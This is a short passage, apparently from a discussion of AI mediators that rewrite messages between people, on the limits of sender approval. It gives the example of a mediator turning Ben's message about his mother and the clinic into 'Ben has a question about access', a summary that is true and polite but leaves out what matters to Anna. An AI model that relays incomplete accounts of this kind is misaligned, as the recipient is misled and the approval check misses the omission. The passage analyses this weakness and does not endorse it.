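Approval also doesn't catch every problem with what the mediator writes. Ben might well approve "Ben has a question about access" because it is true and polite, and he already knows what the question is. Anna would notice what was missing only if she could still see his original message, which mentions his mother and the clinic.
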